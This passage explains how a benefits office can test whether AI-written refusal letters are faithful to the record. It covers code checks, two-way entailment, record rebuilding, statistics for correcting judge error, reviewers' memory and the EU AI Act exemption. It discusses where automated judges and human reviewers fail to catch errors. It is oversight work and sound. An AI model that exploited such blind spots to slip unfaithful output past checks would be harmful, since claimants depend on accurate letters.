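An office that lets a model write each letter has to find the unfaithful letters before it posts them. Every test for this has blind spots, so it makes sense to run several cheap tests and then estimate how many errors still get through. The free-text letter from the previous section is a useful example because it is nearly right:

> We can't pay this benefit at the moment, because your income is 1,450 and the minimum is 1,600. This isn't our final decision, and a review is possible within 30 days.

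Its fault is the phrase "at the moment", which hints at a later payment.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Before testing anything, the office should write down what must survive and what may not appear. For this record, all six fields must survive. The list of things that may not appear could include:

- figures, dates and names that aren't in the record
- a period for the income, such as "monthly"
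- a starting date for the 30 days
- reasons for the refusal other than low income
- advice, promises and predictions
- blame, praise and reassurance

Borderline phrases need a ruling too. The office might accept "We can't pay" as a way to write "refused", or it might decide that the phrase suggests a shortage of money. Small differences in how the rules are worded can greatly change the results. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model judged summaries of conversations against a written checklist. One version of the checklist accepted any claim that was "a reasonable reading" of the conversation. A revision accepted only what the conversation "clearly implied" and tightened a related allowance for closing remarks. The share of consistent summaries that the judge passed then fell from 78.4% to 54.9%.

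The benefits office could use an item from the same checklist to check whether a summary leaves out anything whose absence makes the rest misleading, such as the condition on which a decision depended. A letter that omits "provisional" would fail this check.

### Comparing figures and key words by code

Ordinary code can extract every number from the letter, convert "1,450" and "1450" to the same form, and compare the numbers with those in the record. It can do the same for names and dates. It can also look for negations ("not", "never", "n't") and modal verbs such as "may", "must" and "will". The record lists a review as possible, so "can" and "may" are fine in the sentence about the review, but "will" should be flagged.

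The example letter has the right three numbers. It also has two negations, "can't" and "isn't", while the record has none. Both are harmless because they express the refusal and the provisional status, but a simple comparison would reject the letter. The office therefore needs a list of accepted equivalents, which staff will extend as they review rejected letters.

Code gives the same answer every time and takes very little computing, so the office can run it on every letter. But it doesn't check what sentences mean. It would miss the swapped numbers in "Your income, 1,600, is below the minimum of 1,450", and it would miss an added "at the moment" because the phrase contains nothing for it to compare.

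### Testing entailment in both directions

A checker can test whether the record entails each sentence of the letter, and whether the letter entails each field of the record. *SAUCE* (2026) scores conversation summaries in both directions, for faithfulness and coverage. Its detailed example is a Spanish telephone conversation, summarised from transcripts with progressively more errors from automatic transcription and translation.

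As the errors accumulated, coverage fell steadily and faithfulness fell somewhat. When a description of the topics became more generic, only the coverage score fell, because the description was still accurate. Losing a connection between two facts had the same effect. But both scores fell when the description of a man changed from "buying a car and learning to drive" to "planning to purchase a car". SummaC, an older entailment measure run for comparison, didn't show the decline consistently.

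This single conversation illustrates the method but doesn't show how accurate it is. It also shows why an office should test entailment in both directions. The researchers noticed that the model often wrote more cautiously when its input was poor, and a cautious letter might say only "We have made a decision about your claim." That letter would pass a test of whether the record entails it, even though it conveys none of the record's fields.

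Checkers also make many mistakes on difficult texts, as *FaithBench* showed, so a pass from one of them is weak evidence by itself.

### Rebuilding the record from the letter

Another way to test the letter is to have a separate parser read it and fill in an empty copy of the record. Code then compares this copy with the original field by field. The parser can be a language model, but it must not see the original record, or it could copy the answers. It should also be a different model from the one that wrote the letter, because some models in Reddy and colleagues' study approved most of their own errors.

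Each field needs a "not stated" option. Without it, the parser has to guess when a letter omits the information, and if nearly all refusals are provisional, it will usually guess right. The office can test for guessing by deleting "provisional" from some letters and counting how often the parser still fills it in.

A good parser would recover all six fields from the example letter, but it would drop "at the moment" because the phrase doesn't fit any of them. Adding a seventh field for anything else the letter claims or implies would let the parser record the phrase. This field should normally be empty.

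### Changing one field at a time

The office can also give the model two records that differ in one field and compare the letters. Only the words that express that field should change. Since a model's wording may vary between runs, the office should first generate several letters from the same record to see how much they differ.

| Change to the record | What should change in the letter | A sign of trouble |
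|---|---|---|
| Income from 1,450 to 1,590 | One number | "Only just below the minimum" |
| Status from provisional to final | The sentence about the status | "At the moment" stays |
| 30 days to 60 days | One number | No change at all |
| Claimant's name | The name | A curter or friendlier tone |
| Income to 1,650, outcome still refused | One number | The model invents another reason |

The change of status helps explain the doubtful phrase in the example. If "at the moment" disappears from a final refusal, the model was probably restating the provisional status. If it stays, the model probably adds it to refusals in general. The last row uses a self-contradictory record to test whether the model repeats the mistake or corrects it without saying so.

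### What each test misses

The next table shows which errors each test would catch if the checker and the parser never made mistakes. In practice they do, so a "yes" means only that the test can catch the error.

| Error in the letter | Code | Record entails letter | Letter entails record | Rebuilt record | One field changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Once your income reaches 1,600, we will pay" | Yes, from "will" | Yes | No | Only in the seventh box | No |
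| No mention of the review | Yes, 30 is missing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "We will review it within 30 days" | Yes, from "will" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Income and minimum swapped | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Your monthly income" in every letter | Only if listed | Yes | No | Only in the seventh box | No |
| "You failed to reach the minimum" | Only if listed | Probably not | No | No | No |

Blame is the hardest addition to catch because the letter's claims are all correct. A list of banned words will block "failed", but the model can sound accusing in many other ways, so people have to check the tone of a sample of letters.

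### What to do when a check fails

If any check fails, the office can send the template letter. Asking the model to try again until a letter passes is much riskier. Suppose that a record confuses the model so badly that every attempt contains an error, and that the checks miss one bad letter in five. With a single attempt, the chance of sending a bad letter is 20%. With up to ten attempts, it is

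1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%, because each attempt gives an error another chance to get past the checks. (This assumes that the checks miss errors at random. If they always caught this particular error, retrying would do no harm.)

A false alarm does little harm if the office can send a template letter instead. If the checks reject 6% of 50,000 letters a year, 3,000 claimants get a letter that is stiffer but still correct. The office can therefore make its checks strict. It should also keep the rejected drafts, since a sudden rise in rejections may be the earliest sign that the model or the records have changed.

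### How many clean letters are enough

Suppose that people compare n letters with their records and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, and the letters are independent, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean letters | Upper bound on the error rate | Bad letters a year at that rate, out of 50,000 |
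|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% | about 7,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 letters without an error. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours of reading, which a large office could manage. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the office would have needed about 4,700 letters to show this. It should fix the sample size beforehand, because the bound will be too low if it keeps adding letters until the result looks good.

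The calculation also assumes that the tested letters are representative of those the office sends. Testing 3,000 letters written from only ten records mostly shows how the model handles those ten. Even a proper random sample can miss rare cases. If one refusal in 5,000 rests on an unusual combination of reasons, a sample of 3,000 has a 55% chance of containing none, so the test could miss the problem even if the model gets that combination wrong every time. The office should test such cases separately, with invented records if it has too few real ones.

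### Correcting for the checker's own errors

Reading 3,000 letters after every change is expensive, and an automatic checker can score far more. To turn its flags into an error rate, the office needs two facts about it. Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful letters that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of faithful letters that it passes. If θ is the true rate of unfaithful letters, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of letters flagged is

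p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

The first term is the real errors and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as judges. Take a checker with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 that flags 6% of letters. The true rate is then 0.01/0.75, or about 1.3%. With 7,500 letters, the numbers come out whole:

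| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Faithful | 370 | 7,030 | 7,400 |
| Total | 450 | 7,050 | 7,500 |

Of the 450 flags, 370 are false, or about four in five. Counting every flagged letter as bad would make the model seem more than four times as unreliable as it is. A reviewer who read only the flagged letters would also miss the 20 bad ones that passed.

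The corrected rate is very sensitive to the specificity. The same 6% would give an error rate of 2.6% if the true specificity were 0.96, and zero if it were 0.94. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, the office would need people to label about 1,800 faithful letters.

Many evaluations have far fewer labels than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model's judgments of whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. In the labelled set, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. When it classified fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula gave a negative number, and the researchers set the estimate to zero. But with three false alarms among 94 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere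 from about 1% to 9%. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with resampled data and used the spread of the results as the margin of error. They also resampled whole papers, because pairs from one paper aren't independent. An office could likewise resample whole groups of letters that share a reason for refusal.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise proposes a margin of error for the corrected rate and a way to divide the human labelling that narrows it.

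The formula can't make up for a weak checker. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it. The best checker on *FaithBench* had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, which makes s + c − 1 about 0.15. Any error in the share of flags would then be about six and a half times as large in the estimate. With the office's checker, it would be only a third larger.

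*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model judge in a working system that handled customers' transactions. The judge's sensitivity was only about 0.2, and on one dataset it flagged nothing. The paper estimates that if such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true error rate could be 29% to 56%. This estimate is rough because it uses the share of error types that the judge caught, not the share of individual errors. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about the true error rate.

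That goes slightly too far if the sensitivity is known. If the checker flags none of n letters, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/(s × n), where s is the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and 3,000 unflagged letters, the bound is 0.5%, not 0.1%. But the office can only use this bound if it has measured the sensitivity on errors like those its model makes, because a checker that reliably notices a wrong number may still miss nearly every "at the moment".

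### Testing again after a change

Three thousand clean letters are evidence about only the combination of model, prompt, settings and records that produced them. Changing the model or the prompt changes the probabilities of all possible letters. A change that looks like an improvement can make things worse, as asking for accuracy did in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The office therefore has to draw a new sample before making claims about the new version.

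The checker may also need new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one measurement of sensitivity and specificity for several models assumes that the judge behaves the same way towards all of them. That assumption is doubtful here. If the old model made mistakes with numbers and the new one mostly changes how certain claims sound, the checker's sensitivity could drop sharply even though its program stayed the same. It would then flag fewer errors, and the new model would look better than it is.

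The paper also describes the PPI++ method, which starts from the error rate in a sample labelled by people. It then adjusts that rate by comparing how often the checker flags outputs in the labelled sample and in a larger unlabelled one. The labelled outputs have to come from the system under test, so a new model needs new labels, but the method doesn't require dividing by s + c − 1.

The office can automate some of the retesting. It can run the new version on the old records, rebuild the fields from both sets of letters and have people read every letter whose claims changed. This finds new errors quickly, but it doesn't replace a fresh random sample, particularly if staff adjusted the prompt until it worked on those same records. An office that uses a supplier's model should also ask for a fixed version, or it won't know when to test again.

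### Whether people can catch what the tests miss

Many organisations rely on a person to read the output before using it. How well this works depends on what the person compares the output with. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied people who had to rely on memory.

The researchers began by asking ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarise two 25-second animated videos. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, but the road sign is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the prompt required a neutral, factual summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. Each model summarised each video five times.

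Each of the 20 summaries had between 7 and 21 errors, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details. The models added material, including extra pedestrians and vehicles, in 60% of the summaries and misdescribed something critical in 65%.

These figures are weak evidence of how often models would alter a benefit record. They come from only two videos, one prompt and 20 outputs, too few for a reliable error rate even for video. Understanding a video is also a different task from rewording a text, and requiring at least 300 words about 25 seconds of action is likely to cause padding. One finding is still relevant to rewording, which is that the models added content despite an explicit instruction not to, as GPT-4 did with medical notes.

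Khusainov (2026), in the Russian article *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, reports that 360 US adults started the second part of the study, 331 finished it and the analysis covered 328. Participants watched one of the videos and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. Some summaries had the right sign, and in others the researchers had deliberately swapped it. The participants then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video.

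Among those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one, which is no better than guessing. The second group still answered an average of 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly, and 96.6% of them knew that the accident had happened in daylight, which the summary hadn't mentioned.

Participants who were told that an AI had written the summary didn't do noticeably better than those told that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% of the first group and 43.4% of the second got the sign right, a difference small enough to be chance. This is a reason to doubt that a label like Apple's offers much protection, though it doesn't prove that labels never help.

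The effect has been known since at least 1978, when Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues published experiments in which they misled people about the same two road signs, according to SmarterArticles. False information distorted people's memories more when it came just before the memory test than when it came straight after the event. A doctor or police officer who reads a draft right before approving it may be in a similar position.

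The main limit of the memory experiment is that the researchers planted the error, a single plausible detail about a stranger's accident. The result therefore doesn't show how often a model's own mistakes would change what a professional remembers about a case. An absurd error, like the officer who turned into a frog, presumably wouldn't change anyone's memory.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, came closer to real work by using police reports. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they write that errors in such reports can distort both memory and perceptions of the incident. They found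 that two safeguards, one of which was actively reviewing the report, gave partial protection.

So a review from memory is a poor safeguard, because the draft can alter the memory the reviewer checks it against. The caseworker at the benefits office has an easier job, because the record is still there to compare with the letter. Better still, the caseworker could read the letter, fill in the six fields from it, and only then look at the record. A person would then be doing the parser's job, and a skipped review would leave the fields empty.

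People miss errors even with the source in hand, as the experienced annotators of *FaithBench* did. That study gives no catch rate an office could apply to its own letters, but the office can measure its reviewers' rate by slipping altered letters into their pile and removing them before anything goes out. If reviewers caught 48 of 60 altered letters, their true catch rate would probably be between 68% and 89%.

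The planted errors should be rare, because a reviewer who knows that every third letter is wrong will read more carefully than one who meets a bad letter once in 75. Some should also be easy to overlook, such as a missing "provisional". With the checker in the worked example, reviewers who saw only the flagged letters and caught 80% of the real errors among them would find 64 of the 100 bad letters. The other 36 would go out, 20 because the checker missed them and 16 because the reviewers did. Sending the template whenever the checker raises a flag would stop all 80 flagged errors without a reviewer.

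### The exemption in EU law

A provider may also want to show that a component only rephrases because the claim can have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. One way for a system to become high-risk is to fall under a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Article 6(3) then offers an exemption if the system doesn't pose a significant risk of harm. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the system has to meet one of four conditions:

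- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- it detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment
- it prepares for an assessment

Rephrasing might seem to fit either of the first two. Freshfields, another law firm, gives turning unstructured data into structured data and classifying documents as examples of a narrow procedural task. Writing a letter does the reverse, turning six fields into free text, and leaves the model many more choices. The case for calling the task procedural would be stronger if the model only picked among approved sentences instead of writing the whole letter.

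The second condition requires finished human work. If a caseworker writes a letter and a model smooths the language, that plausibly meets the condition. In the benefits office, however, the decision comes from rules and the model writes the first draft, so there is no finished human text to improve.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission interprets these provisions. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 June 2026 as the end of the consultation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

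The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission's draft gives a new date of 2 December 2027, under a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. For AI in regulated products, the date moves to 2 August 2028. The draft also gives providers and deployers of systems that are already in use and intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply.

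The law firm William Fry reports that the draft treats the four conditions for exemption as a complete list and that the Commission wants them read narrowly. A provider assesses its own system and registers it in an EU database. Profiling, roughly the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, always rules out the exemption. This could affect an office that has the model infer something about each claimant to choose a suitable tone.

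A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into small, harmless-looking parts. According to Cuatrecasas, the exemption doesn't apply to a component of a larger AI system if the system's combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Freshfields describes a limited exception for parts that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

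Where the rephrasing happens therefore matters as much as how faithful it is. A model that summarises a claimant's file for the caseworker who will decide the claim can influence the decision by dropping one "may". A model that writes the letter after the decision can't change it, but the letter can still affect whether the claimant asks for a review, and it would influence later decisions if caseworkers read it in place of the record. If the rules that made the decision are ordinary code, they may not count as AI, because according to the draft, not every automated decision system meets the Act's definition. A provider would need legal advice on where its own system falls.

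### Keeping a record that supports the claim

The claim that a model only rephrases describes both the system's purpose and its behavior. The Commission's draft deals mainly with purpose. A provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents must all describe the same limits, and excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the material promotes them. A supplier that calls its product a formatting tool in its legal assessment and an adviser to claimants in its brochure would undermine its own case. The office may also take on the provider's obligations if it gives a general writing tool a high-risk purpose.

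EU AI Regulation Decoded recommends a dated classification decision with a named owner, supporting evidence and a schedule for reviewing it. For a rephrasing component, useful evidence would include:

- the lists of what must survive and what may not appear, with the rulings on borderline phrases
- a description of what the model receives and where its output goes, showing that it can't change the decision
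- the versions of the model, prompt, settings and checks, with the date of every change
- for each version, how the office drew its sample, how many letters people read, what errors they found and the resulting upper bound
- the checker's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of labelled letters behind them
- the reviewers' catch rate on planted errors

Passing these checks does not guarantee the exemption, because a component can rephrase text without changing its meaning and still belong to a high-risk system. But a high error rate would make a claim to the exemption hard to defend, because a model that presents a possible review as a promised one is doing more than a procedural task.

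For each letter, the office should also log the record as the model received it, the model's draft, the result of each check and the text that went out. Without saved drafts, the office would be in the same position as a police department that uses Draft One. If a claimant says that the letter never mentioned a review, the office can use the log to answer in minutes and to search for every other letter with the same fault.
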